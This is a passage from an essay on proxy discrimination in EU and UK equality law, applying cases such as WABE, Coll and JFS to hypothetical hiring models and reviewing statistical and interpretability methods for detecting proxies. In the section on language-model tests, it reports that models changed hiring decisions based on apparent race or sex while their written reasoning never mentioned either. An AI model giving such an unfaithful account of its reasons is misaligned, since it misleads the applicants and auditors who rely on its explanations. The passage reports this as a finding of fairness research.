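The Court was more generous to claimants in *WABE* (2021), which joined the cases of two German employers whose dress rules affected Muslim women. A ban on every visible political, philosophical or religious sign was not direct discrimination, because everybody may have a religion or belief. But a ban on conspicuous, large signs was liable to be direct discrimination, because some religions require their followers to wear one, such as a head covering. Weerts and colleagues point out that such a ban also applies to someone wearing a very large political badge. The Court therefore accepted a close tie between the criterion and religion, which EU judges call an inextricable link, even though the rule could also hurt people whose reasons were not religious.

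### What exact correspondence means in the UK

UK judges have been stricter, treating a criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic only if the two correspond exactly. As Weerts and colleagues explain the test, everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, but the criterion need not disadvantage the whole group. UK judges would probably have rejected the claim in *WABE*, because the rule there also disadvantaged anyone who wanted to wear a large political badge.

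The leading discussion is in the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Coll) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017). Prisoners released on licence may have to live in supervised single-sex hostels. There were 94 hostels for men, several in London, and six for women, none in London. Ms Coll had lived in London for almost all her adult life but had to spend more than nine months in a hostel in Bedford. The government argued that some women got places near home, so the disadvantage did not correspond exactly to sex. Lady Hale, with whom the other judges agreed, replied that exact correspondence matters only where the criterion is something other than a protected characteristic. The hostels allocated places by sex, so no proxy was involved.

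Lady Hale also held that direct discrimination does not have to hurt every member of a group, and relied on an older case about schools. Birmingham's council had fewer places for girls than for boys in its selective schools, so girls needed a higher mark to get in. Some girls still got in, but others were refused with a mark that would have been enough for a boy. Their treatment was direct discrimination even though the shortage was a historical accident. Women who score between 60 and 70 in the hiring example are in the same position as the girls who were refused, except that the employer's model reaches the higher cutoff through a feature and never uses sex itself. Lady Hale added that the same conduct cannot be both direct and indirect discrimination, so a court has to choose between them.

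A year later, the UK Supreme Court found in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018) that support for same-sex marriage was not a proxy for sexual orientation. A gay man in Belfast had ordered a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage", and the bakery's Christian owners refused to make it and refunded him. The trial judge held that such support could not be separated from sexual orientation, and awarded him £500. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people of every orientation support gay marriage. The bakery would also have sold him a cake without the slogan, and would have refused the slogan to a heterosexual customer. Gay customers may well be more likely to order such a cake, but that correlation did not matter.

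Lady Hale contrasted the bakery with the hotel in *Preddy v Bull* (2013), which let double rooms only to married couples and turned away two men in a civil partnership. The hotel's rule was direct discrimination because at the time only a man and a woman could marry. But the hotel also refused unmarried heterosexual couples, so not everyone the rule disadvantaged was gay. The correspondence was exact only among the couples the hotel accepted, who were all heterosexual. Weerts and colleagues' version of the test does not quite cover this case.

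The barrister Masters (2017), in *Identifying direct discrimination in "proxy cases"*, interprets exact correspondence more strictly, as requiring the protected group and the disadvantaged group to overlap completely. On that view *Coll* fits because every woman ran a greater risk of being placed in a distant hostel, even if not every woman was placed in one. Two other Supreme Court decisions that Masters discusses went against the claimants. In *Patmalniece* (2011), the state refused a Latvian claimant pension credit under a test of habitual residence. British citizens could also fail the test, for example after a long absence, so it did not correspond exactly to nationality. In *Onu v Taiwo* (2016), employers had mistreated two Nigerian domestic workers whose visas left them dependent on those employers. No British citizen could have been in that position, but many other foreign nationals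 were not in it either, and the Court held that a vulnerable immigration status was not a proxy for nationality.

| Case | Criterion | Could it hurt people outside the group? | Could members of the group escape it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* | Pregnancy | No | Yes, most women | Direct |
| *James* | State pension age | Not among people aged 60 to 64 | Yes, men of 65 and over | Direct |
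| *Preddy* | Not being married | Yes, unmarried heterosexual couples | No | Direct |
| *WABE* | Wearing a large sign | Yes, wearers of political signs | Yes, believers who wear none | Liable to be direct |
| *Jyske Finans* | Birth outside the EU and EFTA | Yes | Yes | Neither direct nor indirect |
| *Patmalniece* | No habitual residence | Yes, some British citizens | Yes | Not direct |
| *Taiwo* | Vulnerable immigration status | No | Yes, many foreign nationals | Not direct |
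| *Ashers* | Wanting a particular slogan | Yes | Yes | Not direct |

*Dekker* and *Taiwo* had opposite results, although in both cases the criterion could hurt only members of the group and left many of them untouched. The girls' school example from Kelly-Lyth's article follows the same pattern. If a model marks down applicants who attended a girls' school, everyone it marks down is a woman, but most women went to other schools. *Dekker* supports a direct discrimination claim against the model's user, though a UK employer could cite *Taiwo* in reply. *Dekker* seems the better guide because a girls' school admits pupils by sex, whereas the domestic workers' vulnerability came from the terms of a particular visa, a difference that can't be established by counting who gains and who loses.

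### A deterministic link

Weerts and colleagues propose a principle that would explain most of these results. In their view, a claim of indirect discrimination needs only a probabilistic relationship between the criterion and the characteristic, but inherent direct discrimination needs a deterministic one. They start from the "but for" question the House of Lords asked in *James*, where Mr James would have reached pension age but for his sex. A same-sex couple could say they would be married but for their sexual orientation, and a Muslim woman could say she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. In each case the characteristic determines whether the person meets the criterion, rather than just making it more likely.

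The principle also explains *Kalliri*, the case on the minimum height for police recruits. A woman of 1.65 metres might have been taller than 1.70 metres if she had been a man, but nobody can know that, since plenty of men are shorter than that. Similarly, a mother who took a career break may well believe that she would have stayed at work if she had been a man, but some fathers take breaks too, and some mothers do not. Rules about height and career breaks therefore fall under indirect discrimination, even if they exclude far more women than men.

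A deterministic link in this sense differs from a very high correlation. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with 1994 US census records that researchers often use to test models. In the column for relationship to the head of the household, one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands was recorded as female, and three of the 2,331 listed as wives were recorded as male. Despite these exceptions, Weerts and colleagues regard both categories as almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, because the words themselves refer to it. All 23 people born in Laos had the same recorded race, but a court would be less likely to accept that birthplace and race are inextricably linked. The sample is tiny, and after *Jyske Finans* a claimant would struggle to argue that a person's birthplace would have been different but for their race.

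This is a reading of the cases, and no court has announced it as a rule. Weerts and colleagues say that the judgments had not spelled it out and that, as far as they know, earlier legal writing had not either. They describe the Court of Justice's approach as intuitive and sometimes inconsistent. *Taiwo* is hard to reconcile with this reading. The two workers could have argued that they would not have held those visas but for their foreign nationality, which is as certain as any claim Mr James could make about his pension. A defender of the reading might answer that nationality was only part of the background to their mistreatment, and courts do draw that distinction.

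### When the proxy has been the reason for the outcome

A stand-in for the group is unlawful only if the decision-maker uses it to treat someone less favourably, so it is not enough that a CV or an X-ray reveals the group. Finding that the treatment would not have happened but for the person's group does not show that the decision-maker did this, because almost every event has many conditions without which it would not have happened. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employee of a women-only gym who loses her job after stealing from a bag in the changing room. A man would not have had access to the room, so in one sense she would still have the job but for her sex, even though the gym dismissed her for theft.

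The UK case of *B v A* followed this reasoning. A manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that if she had been a man, he would never have had a relationship with her and so would never have dismissed her. The tribunal held that the breakdown of the relationship was the reason for the dismissal and that her sex was only a background factor.

The proxy must have had a significant influence on the outcome, but it does not have to be the only cause or even the main one. Weerts and colleagues take the phrase "significant influence" from the case law and note that courts have not made it a strict threshold. When a model treats someone less favourably, it most likely does so by giving them a lower score. Suppose that naming a girls' school lowers an applicant's score by one point out of a hundred. If she misses the cutoff for an interview by twenty points, it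 is hard to say that the school significantly influenced her rejection. If she misses it by half a point, she would have got the interview without the deduction. The same deduction may therefore give two women claims of very different strength. Showing what an input contributed to a decision takes technical tests, which are easier to run when the proxy is one named feature than when it consists of thousands of pixels.

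### Criteria made up of several inputs

In the decided cases, the criterion was a single fact about a person. A model can combine facts, and two inputs that are weak proxies separately may be a perfect proxy together. Weerts and colleagues call this a complex proxy and give the example of a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Attending the school is a weak indicator of sex, since many former pupils are women, and being over a minimum age indicates almost nothing. But if the minimum age is high enough, everyone who meets both conditions is a man.

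Suppose the school first admitted girls in 1990, and a model in 2026 gives extra points to former pupils who are over 55. Those pupils had all turned 18 before any girl arrived, so they are all men. No woman can earn the points, but neither can a man who went to another school. If exact correspondence means that everyone disadvantaged must belong to the group, this criterion lacks it, and a woman's direct claim based on the criterion fails. Weerts and colleagues nonetheless regard such a criterion as inherently discriminatory, and *Preddy* supports them, because the hotel also turned away people from the favoured group. If the school had admitted only girls and the model deducted points from former pupils, only women would lose, and the claim would fit the usual wording of the test better.

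The question is harder when a system combines many inputs. A system that chooses advertisements by location may respond to whether a phone has been in a men's or women's toilet, or in a mosque, without anyone labelling those places. Someone who studied the coordinates could still work out what the combination meant. But a language model that reads CVs may rely on hundreds of words, each only slightly more common among women. Even if those words together identified every woman in the pool, it would be hard to argue that any given applicant would have written differently but for her sex. On the deterministic reading, the combination would then be only a very good predictor of sex. Weerts and colleagues say it is not yet clear how wide a range of complex proxies the courts will consider.

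### The three hiring systems

System A is probably directly discriminatory. It rejects women who score between 60 and 70 and hires men with the same scores, based on a feature that every woman has and no man has. The right comparison is between people with the same score, just as the House of Lords compared people of the same age in *James*. Among applicants in the disputed range, the higher cutoff excludes 100 women and no men. It also applies to every woman in the pool, so the system meets even the strict version of exact correspondence that Masters describes. The feature also clearly affects the outcome, since without it those women's cutoff would be 60 and they would be hired.

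If a feature records whether an applicant uses "Mr" or "Ms", its link to sex is a matter of definition. Opinions differ on whether a turn of phrase stands in for sex if it happened to appear in all the women's applications and none of the men's. Sargeant and Magnusson define an exact proxy as any feature that corresponds exactly to the protected characteristic, which would include the phrase. Weerts and colleagues would also require a plausible causal explanation. The match might not hold for the next thousand applicants anyway.

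The rejected women would not all have equally good claims either. System A rejects 700 women, but 600 of them scored below 60 and would have been rejected under the men's cutoff too. Lady Hale's remark that every girl in Birmingham faced the risk of needing a higher mark gives those 600 some support. Still, Weerts and colleagues think a claimant is most likely to succeed if the proxy changed her own result, which is true of the other 100.

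System B is the hard case because its higher cutoff excludes 10 men as well as 90 women who would otherwise have been hired. In the UK, a direct discrimination claim based on the criterion alone would probably fail because of the ten men, as the claim in *Patmalniece* did because some British citizens could also fail the residence test. In the EU, the ten men may not defeat the claim, because the Court of Justice accepted in *WABE* that a rule could be direct discrimination even if it also disadvantaged some people outside the protected group. But that ruling depended on a religious duty to wear the sign, and the fact that nine in ten women and one in ten men have a feature does not by itself establish a similar connection between the feature and sex. If the feature is membership of a women's professional network that also admits a few men, a claimant can reasonably argue that her membership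 depends on her sex. If it is part-time work, she almost certainly has to claim indirect discrimination.

System C does not discriminate directly. Its only criterion is the score, with the same cutoff of 60 for everyone. The score does not stand in for sex, since men and women both score on each side of the cutoff, and no woman can say that her score would have been higher but for her sex. The employer still has to answer for hiring 250 women and 400 men, but on a claim of indirect discrimination it may try to justify using the score.

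### Whether the law should distinguish 90 per cent from 100

Kelly-Lyth reports that Gerards and Xenidis, who studied algorithmic discrimination for the European Commission in 2020, could not tell from the case law whether a proxy needs an overlap of nearly 100 per cent or whether 90 or even 80 would do. Systems A and B both hold a woman who scores 65 and has the feature to a cutoff of 70 and reject her. Each would have hired her without the feature. It is hard to explain to her why the employer should have a defence just because ten men have the same feature.

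An exact test is also easy to avoid. If System A included one man who has the feature and scores 65, the higher cutoff would exclude 100 women and one man. On a literal reading, the employer would then be allowed to try to justify a rule that it could not have defended without him. Masters notes that a claimant does not need exact correspondence if the criterion is a sham, as when a manager manipulates redundancy scores to get rid of a woman. But that exception depends on bad faith, and a model can learn System B's rule from old decisions without anyone acting in bad faith.

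The best argument for the line is that direct discrimination generally has no defence, so employers need to be able to identify its boundary in advance. Height, part-time work, career breaks and many other ordinary criteria are correlated with sex, some of them strongly. If a strong correlation were enough, an employer could not keep such a criterion even when the job required it, and indirect discrimination, which allows competing interests to be balanced, would cover little more than weak correlations. The woman whom System B rejects still has a remedy, because she can make the employer justify the model.

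Any lower threshold would also be unstable. In System B, 90 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have the feature, so when 1,000 of each apply, 90 per cent of the people who have it are women. If 1,000 women and 100 men apply, that share rises to 99 per cent. If 1,000 women and 9,000 men apply, it falls to 50 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would therefore make the same model directly discriminatory in some years and not in others, depending on how many women and men applied.

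These arguments weigh against a lower threshold, but they do not show that the number of outsiders should decide whether a criterion stands in for the group. It is easier to defend a distinction based on how the criterion is linked to the protected characteristic. Pregnancy, a sex-based pension age and the word "husband" depend on sex by biology, law or definition, and a few odd entries in the data do not change that. Part-time work does not depend on sex in any of these ways, whatever percentage of part-time workers are women. This distinction would deal with the employer who adds one man to System A, and it would keep most ordinary criteria within indirect discrimination.

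It would also leave out many versions of System B, which is uncomfortable because System B learned its two cutoffs from recruiters who held women to a higher standard. A recruiter who rejected everyone she believed was a woman would discriminate directly even if she were wrong one time in ten, because her reason would still be sex. A claimant cannot make that argument from the criterion alone, because she has to show why the model penalises the feature.

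## Measuring whether a model contains a proxy and uses it

A claimant who says that a model used a proxy for her sex has to show that some input, or combination of inputs, reveals sex, and that the decision depended on it. Weerts and colleagues call the first proxy capacity and the second proxy use. Capacity is much easier to find. For example, a computer can predict skin colour from almost any photograph of a face, but that does not mean every face-recognition system treats people differently because of their skin colour.

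An employer that records its applicants' sex can test whether its own model contains a proxy for sex and uses it. A rejected applicant usually has neither the model nor other applicants' data, so her claim may depend on what the employer has to prove or disclose.

### How much an input reveals

The simplest check of capacity is a measure of association, such as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Weerts and colleagues calculated it for the 48,842 people in the 1994 census data. A person's relationship to the head of the household was the strongest candidate for a proxy for sex, scoring 0.271, ahead of marital status at 0.112 and occupation at 0.099. The relationship categories "husband" and "wife" identify sex almost perfectly, even though 0.271 looks harmless on a scale that Weerts and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 1.

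The score of 0.271 looks low partly because of its scale. The published counts give that figure only with natural logarithms, and on that scale an input that revealed everyone's sex would score about 0.64. Knowing a person's relationship category therefore removes about 43 per cent of the uncertainty about their sex. The score is also an average over everyone in the data, of whom only 45 per cent are husbands or wives. Most of the other categories contain similar numbers of men and women, which lowers the average.

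A contingency table, which counts how often each pair of values occurs together, makes the pattern obvious. It also suits the legal question better, because a claimant needs a link for only part of a group, like the men aged 60 to 64 in the swimming pool case. But a table of one input against sex can't detect a combination such as attending a former boys' school and being over a certain age. To detect combinations, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the characteristic from the inputs, and using its success as the measure of capacity. The second model should be the same type as the employer's, because a linear formula might miss the school-and-age combination, while a decision tree, which splits people by one input after another, would find it.

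The second model's accuracy means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be. For *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers replaced the names and pronouns in letters for applicants to a medical residency programme with female ones. Language models still predicted the applicant's sex with 63 per cent accuracy, and with 60 per cent after the researchers also masked the most revealing words. If 60 per cent of the applicants had been men, always guessing "man" would also have been 60 per cent accurate. A score that gives both sexes equal weight avoids this problem. On one such score, the models reached 57 per cent before the masking, so the letters still revealed a little about the applicant's sex.

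### A threshold that allows for the size of the group

Someone then has to decide how much proxy capacity is too much. According to Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, American lenders often sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists, but regulators have given them no firm numerical cutoffs, so Sharma proposes a rule. He works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so it stands to gain if lenders adopt them.

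The test looks for the single most revealing value of an input, or range of values if the input is a number. Let π be the group's share of all applicants. Dividing π by 1 − π gives the odds that a random applicant belongs to the group. Learning that the applicant has a certain value multiplies those odds by *B*, which is how many times more common the value is inside the group than outside it. Sharma flags the input if the group's share among people with some value is at least

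*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

The formula adjusts the cutoff to the size of the group. Suppose a lender instead flagged a value whenever at least 95 per cent of the people with it belonged to one group (odds of 19 to 1). If the group makes up half of all applicants, the starting odds are 1 to 1, so to be flagged the value has to be at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside. If the group makes up 3 per cent, the starting odds are 3 to 97, and the value has to be about 614 times as common. A fixed cutoff would therefore miss many proxies for small minorities. If the lender fixes *B* at 19, the cutoff is still 95 per cent for the larger group but falls to 37 per cent for the smaller one.

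In System B, 90 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have the feature, so *B* is 9. The test would not flag it if the threshold for *B* were 19, which corresponds to a cutoff of 95 per cent, but would if the threshold were 3, which corresponds to 75 per cent. *B* stays the same when the mix of applicants changes, so a threshold on *B* would not classify the same model differently from year to year.

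Looking for an input's most revealing value also finds proxies that averages hide. Sharma simulated a group that made up 20 per cent of the population but about 83 per cent of the people in a narrow band near the middle of an input's range. The correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02. His test estimated the group's share of the band at 78 per cent, which was close to the true figure but just too low for the test to flag the input at *B* = 19.

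On the census data, the test flagged "husband" with a *B* of about 2,500 and "wife" with 667. It also flagged some countries of birth, such as Vietnam and Jamaica, as proxies for race. But Sharma's results show why a flag can't settle the legal question. The test flagged work in private households as a proxy for being a woman because 94 per cent of the 242 people in that occupation were women, although domestic work, unlike "wife", does not refer to sex by definition. It also flagged birth in Ecuador as a proxy for the small racial category "other", although only 27 per cent of the 45 people born there belonged to it. An employer that rejected everyone born in Ecuador would mostly reject people outside that category, so a court that required exact correspondence would not accept birth in Ecuador as a stand-in for it.

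Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to each organisation and suggests using inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This is convenient for lenders, but it means they judge existing practice by a standard taken from that practice.

### Chance findings and guessed labels

The more inputs an auditor tests, the more of them will look like proxies by chance. Suppose half of a pool of applicants are women, and 1,000 unusual words each appear in exactly five CVs. If none of the words has anything to do with sex, the chance that all five CVs containing a given word come from women is 1 in 32, so about 31 of the words will look like perfect proxies. Weerts and colleagues warn that combinations of inputs and subgroups of people make the number of comparisons grow exponentially.

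Sharma reduces the risk by ignoring values that fewer than 30 people have, such as Laos, and by using a cautious lower estimate of the group's share. But a cautious estimate for each value does not correct for testing hundreds of values. The safest check is to repeat the test on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

American lenders seldom know an applicant's race, so they estimate it, often from surname and address. These estimates tend to make proxies harder to detect. Suppose an estimator gives every member of a group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. If 95 per cent of the people with a certain value of an input belong to the group, the average estimate for them is only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so a test with a 95 per cent cutoff misses that value. Sharma lowers the cutoff to compensate. His correction assumes that the estimator's errors are unrelated to the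 input being tested, and this assumption fails for postcodes if the estimator used the address.

### Changing the input to see whether the decision changes

The usual way to test whether a model uses a suspected proxy is to change the proxy, keep everything else the same and run the model again. In System B, removing the feature changes the decision for a woman who scores 65, but not for one who scores 45 or 85. Kelly-Lyth thinks such a simulation could help a claimant show that a comparable person without her protected characteristic would have done better.

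*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as an intermediate calculation within a program that is both closely associated with the protected group and able to change the final decision. In one example, a bank infers race from postcodes and lends to white applicants. To hide this, it also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing, so that approval is no longer associated with race. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this, but the program still contains the step that sorts postcodes by race. In another example, the bank approves applicants from a set of postcodes that, taken together, has no association with race. This is not proxy use, because the bank could have inferred race from the postcodes but did not.

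They measure influence by replacing the result of the intermediate step with that of a randomly chosen person and counting how often the decision changes. They measure association with a score from 0 to 1 that reaches 1 only if the proxy and the group each predict the other. The table applies both measures to the hiring example. It includes the weaker version of System B, which has the same two cutoffs.

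| | System A | System B | Weaker version of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men with the feature | 1,000 and 0 | 900 and 100 | 600 and 400 |
| Women's share of people with the feature | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| *B* in Sharma's test | No upper limit | 9 | 1.5 |
| Association in Datta and colleagues' test | 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Influence on decisions | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The feature's average influence is 5 per cent in all three systems, because in each of them it matters only to the tenth of applicants who score between 60 and 70, and a random replacement changes it half the time. An auditor who checked only for capacity would probably clear the weaker version, although its higher cutoff still turns away more women than men. For applicants who score between 60 and 70, the feature decides the outcome. A claim of direct discrimination concerns one person's treatment, so the average is a poor guide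 to whether that person has a case.

Requiring prediction in both directions makes sense because almost any characteristic can be predicted from enough inputs combined, so a one-way test would find a proxy in nearly every model. But the requirement fits the case law badly. *Dekker* treated discrimination based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, yet if 50 of the 1,000 women in the hiring example were pregnant, pregnancy would score only 0.02 for association with sex, because knowing that someone is a woman does little to predict whether she is pregnant.

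Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can meet four conditions that seem reasonable. One is that replacing a characteristic with an exact predictor of it should not change the verdict. Another is that a model has no proxy use if its inputs are unrelated to the characteristic. Two steps in a program can cancel each other out in the final decision, as in the bank's disguised scheme, so their method needs the program itself. It works for decision trees and simple formulas, but it can miss a proxy made up of many separate calculations that each have little influence.

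Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, instead ask what would happen if the proxy had really been different, including everything that would have changed along with it. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a model for selecting software engineers that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Changing the subject on the application form barely affects the score. But if the applicant had really studied software engineering, she would have started programming earlier, gained more experience and scored higher. On the causal definition, this model can discriminate through degree subject even though it hardly uses that input. The result depends on a diagram of what causes what, which the employer and the claimant may well draw differently.

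Both approaches are hard to apply when the proxy has no clear opposite value. Removing the word "women's" from a CV is easy, but there is no obvious way to rewrite a whole CV as if a man had written it without changing its content. For photographs, a common technique highlights the pixels that most affect a decision. This can show that a model is sensitive to a person's face, but not whether it is responding to skin colour or to another feature of the face.

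### Tests inside language models

With language models, researchers can try to change what the model has inferred instead of rewriting the text. As the model processes a CV, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a characteristic, such as sex, from those numbers. It tests only whether the activations contain that information, which may not affect the model's answer.

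To test whether a model uses a proxy, researchers have to alter its activations and see whether the output changes. *It's How You Ask* (2026), which did not concern hiring, swapped activations between pairs of prompts that differed in whether the wording was more typical of men or of women. Swapping changed the output most in the early layers, where a probe could also best detect the difference. But a swap carries over everything that differs between two prompts, so it can't isolate gender from the rest of the wording.

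*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that hiring models can act on inferred race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised CVs of IT workers, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, but possibly because of the colleges' prestige or location. So Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial texts to find the direction in which a model's activations differ between Black and white people. They then moved every candidate's activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

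Before the edit, gaps in interview rates reached 7.6 percentage points in this test and another with realistic job details. Afterwards, they were typically below 2.5 points. Since the direction came from texts unrelated to these CVs, inferred race is the most likely explanation for much of the original gap. Some doubt remains because an edit can also change decisions by damaging the model. A cruder edit, which deleted the direction altogether, left some models unable to give valid answers. An equally large edit in an unrelated direction would be a useful control.

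Test results depend heavily on the conditions of the test. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, Karvonen and Marks found little difference between groups. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in one model rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Chen and Xiao found that the form of the question can matter as much. When language models had to choose between two CVs, one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 of the other's. When the models could declare a tie, most models did so in at least 94 per cent of comparisons. A test should therefore reproduce the employer's setting and the kind of decision the employer asks the model to make.

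A model's own explanation is not a reliable substitute for measurement. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which one model changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either characteristic. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar unstated preferences in loan decisions, where five models favoured women. Across three tasks and six models, every such preference based on sex favoured women, and every one based on race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The direction of the preference is no defence, because men and white applicants can also claim direct discrimination.

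Some studies of hiring models do not test proxies. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 language models profiles that stated each candidate's group. The models trained to follow instructions chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. This shows that models use a characteristic when it is stated, but not whether they also use one that they have to infer. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) comes closer to testing that. For credit scoring, the researchers left the applicant's sex out of the prompt and changed only the model's internal representation of it.

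The clearest example of models containing a potential proxy without detectably using it comes from three small models in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026). The study measured how strongly the models' activations resembled those for people who describe themselves as experts. Pushing the activations towards those of novices cut one model's hiring rate from 78 to 53 per cent, so this internal measure of competence can affect decisions. This measure also varied with details such as income, race and sex, although the differences by race and sex were not always significant. But hiring rates did not differ significantly when candidates' names indicated different races and sexes.

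Fuentes and Mueller regard the internal differences as bias, and they may be right to worry that later training could cause those differences to affect decisions. A discrimination claim would still fail on those results, because nobody in the test was treated worse. An auditor should also look at how close the decisions were. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a mortgage test that compares Black and white names within each band of credit scores, and records how strongly the model's output favored approval as well as whether it approved. A small shift in that measure can change the decision in a borderline case, though not for most applicants.

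### Proof when the model is closed

Methods that edit or take apart a model require access to it. An outsider can sometimes learn a lot from its outputs, as Huang and Hooker did with car insurance quotes in Illinois, but the result can depend on how the uncertainty is calculated. Their test for proxies compares a rating factor's effect on prices with and without race in the calculation. The standard formula treats the two estimates as independent, which overstates the uncertainty because both come from the same prices. The test found no statistically significant change at any of the 34 insurers with this formula, but found one at all 34 with a corrected formula. The insurers' lawyers could have presented the first result as proof that there was no discrimination, although a failure to find discrimination is not evidence that there is none.

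A rejected job applicant normally has only her own application and the refusal as evidence. Kelly-Lyth argues that the applicant's main obstacle is finding the facts that would shift the burden of proof to the employer, because EU equality law does not directly require employers to disclose anything. Once the burden has shifted, an employer that can't explain how its model works may be unable to justify an indirect disadvantage, and it will lose a direct discrimination claim if it can't give a non-discriminatory reason for the outcome.

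The Court of Justice has made it easier for some claimants to shift the burden of proof. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements under a system that its workers could not understand, and men's average pay was 6.85 per cent higher than women's. The Court held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to an opaque hiring model. But the claimant would still need figures for the group, and hiring totals would help her more with an indirect claim than with a direct one, because they do not reveal whether the model uses separate cutoffs for different groups.

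*Meister* (2012) dealt with a claimant who had no figures. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, applied twice to a German software company, which rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. The Court held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. However, a national court deciding whether to presume discrimination could consider the company's refusal to give her any information, along with facts such as her suitable qualifications. Kelly-Lyth reports that Gerards and Xenidis propose similar treatment for a refusal to disclose how an algorithm performs. *Meister* supports that proposal, but it does not make such a refusal enough by itself to presume discrimination.

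UK law also has a two-stage test. Under section 136 of the Equality Act, a claimant must first prove facts from which the court could find discrimination if there were no other explanation. The court must then find in her favour unless the employer shows that it did not discriminate. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), a postman had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs with his employer, which did not call the people who had rejected him as witnesses. The Supreme Court held that a tribunal may draw conclusions from this but does not have to. A claimant therefore takes a risk if she relies on the employer's silence about its model. Tribunals can order employers to disclose relevant documents, but only after she has started a claim. American claimants depend largely on a similar process, pre-trial discovery, as in *Mobley v Workday*, a case about hiring software.

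Data protection law can give an applicant information before she sues. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

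The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, which excludes many cases in which a manager weighs a score along with other evidence. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court narrowed this exclusion by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same rule may cover a hiring score that managers almost always follow.

An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is in effect a test of proxy use. The woman who scores 65 in System B could learn that she would have been hired without the feature, but not that far more women than men have the feature, because her right covers only her own data. Kelly-Lyth makes the same criticism of data protection rights in general, and proposes requiring employers to publish assessments of how their systems affect different groups.

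## Whether the group was the reason for the decision

The woman who scores 65 under System B and loses the job has another way to claim direct discrimination. She can argue that the model penalises a feature she has only because past recruiters held women to a higher standard, so her sex was the reason for her rejection. UK lawyers call this subjective direct discrimination, meaning that the protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker, consciously or not. The fact that ten men also lose out because of the feature weakens this argument less than it weakens a claim about the criterion itself. But courts developed this idea by asking what had influenced people, and in her case a formula made the decision.

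### Reasons and motives

Mr Nagarajan had brought race discrimination proceedings against London Regional Transport. When he later applied to it for a job, interviewers who knew about the proceedings turned him down. He claimed victimisation, which means treating someone badly for having complained of discrimination. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that he did not need to show that knowing about the proceedings had consciously motivated the interviewers. According to XpertHR's *Race discrimination*, it was enough that his earlier complaints had significantly influenced the outcome, even subconsciously.

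Lord Nicholls took the same view of direct discrimination. Thompsons Solicitors' *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* quotes his remark that people need protection from "unrecognised prejudice" as much as from deliberate discrimination. The case summary *Bias may not be intentional* records his acceptance that an employer may genuinely believe race had nothing to do with a rejection, but a tribunal may still infer from the evidence that race was the reason.

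The UK Supreme Court explained the difference between reasons and motives in *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009). JFS, a Jewish school with far more applicants than places, gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. It refused a boy because the Office did not recognise his Italian mother's conversion to Judaism through a non-Orthodox synagogue. The school was sincerely following religious law, but five of the nine judges held that it had discriminated directly on grounds of ethnic origin, because its test depended on descent.

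Lord Phillips distinguished the motive for a decision from the facts that determined it. He imagined a shopkeeper who tells a fat black man that he does not serve people like him. A court has to find out whether the shopkeeper refused because of the man's weight or his colour. If it was his colour, the shopkeeper's reason for objecting to it is irrelevant. Lady Hale added that courts need to examine someone's thinking only if the criterion is in doubt. It was not in doubt at JFS, but in recruitment the stated criterion is usually merit, and the person choosing may be selecting by race or sex without realising it.

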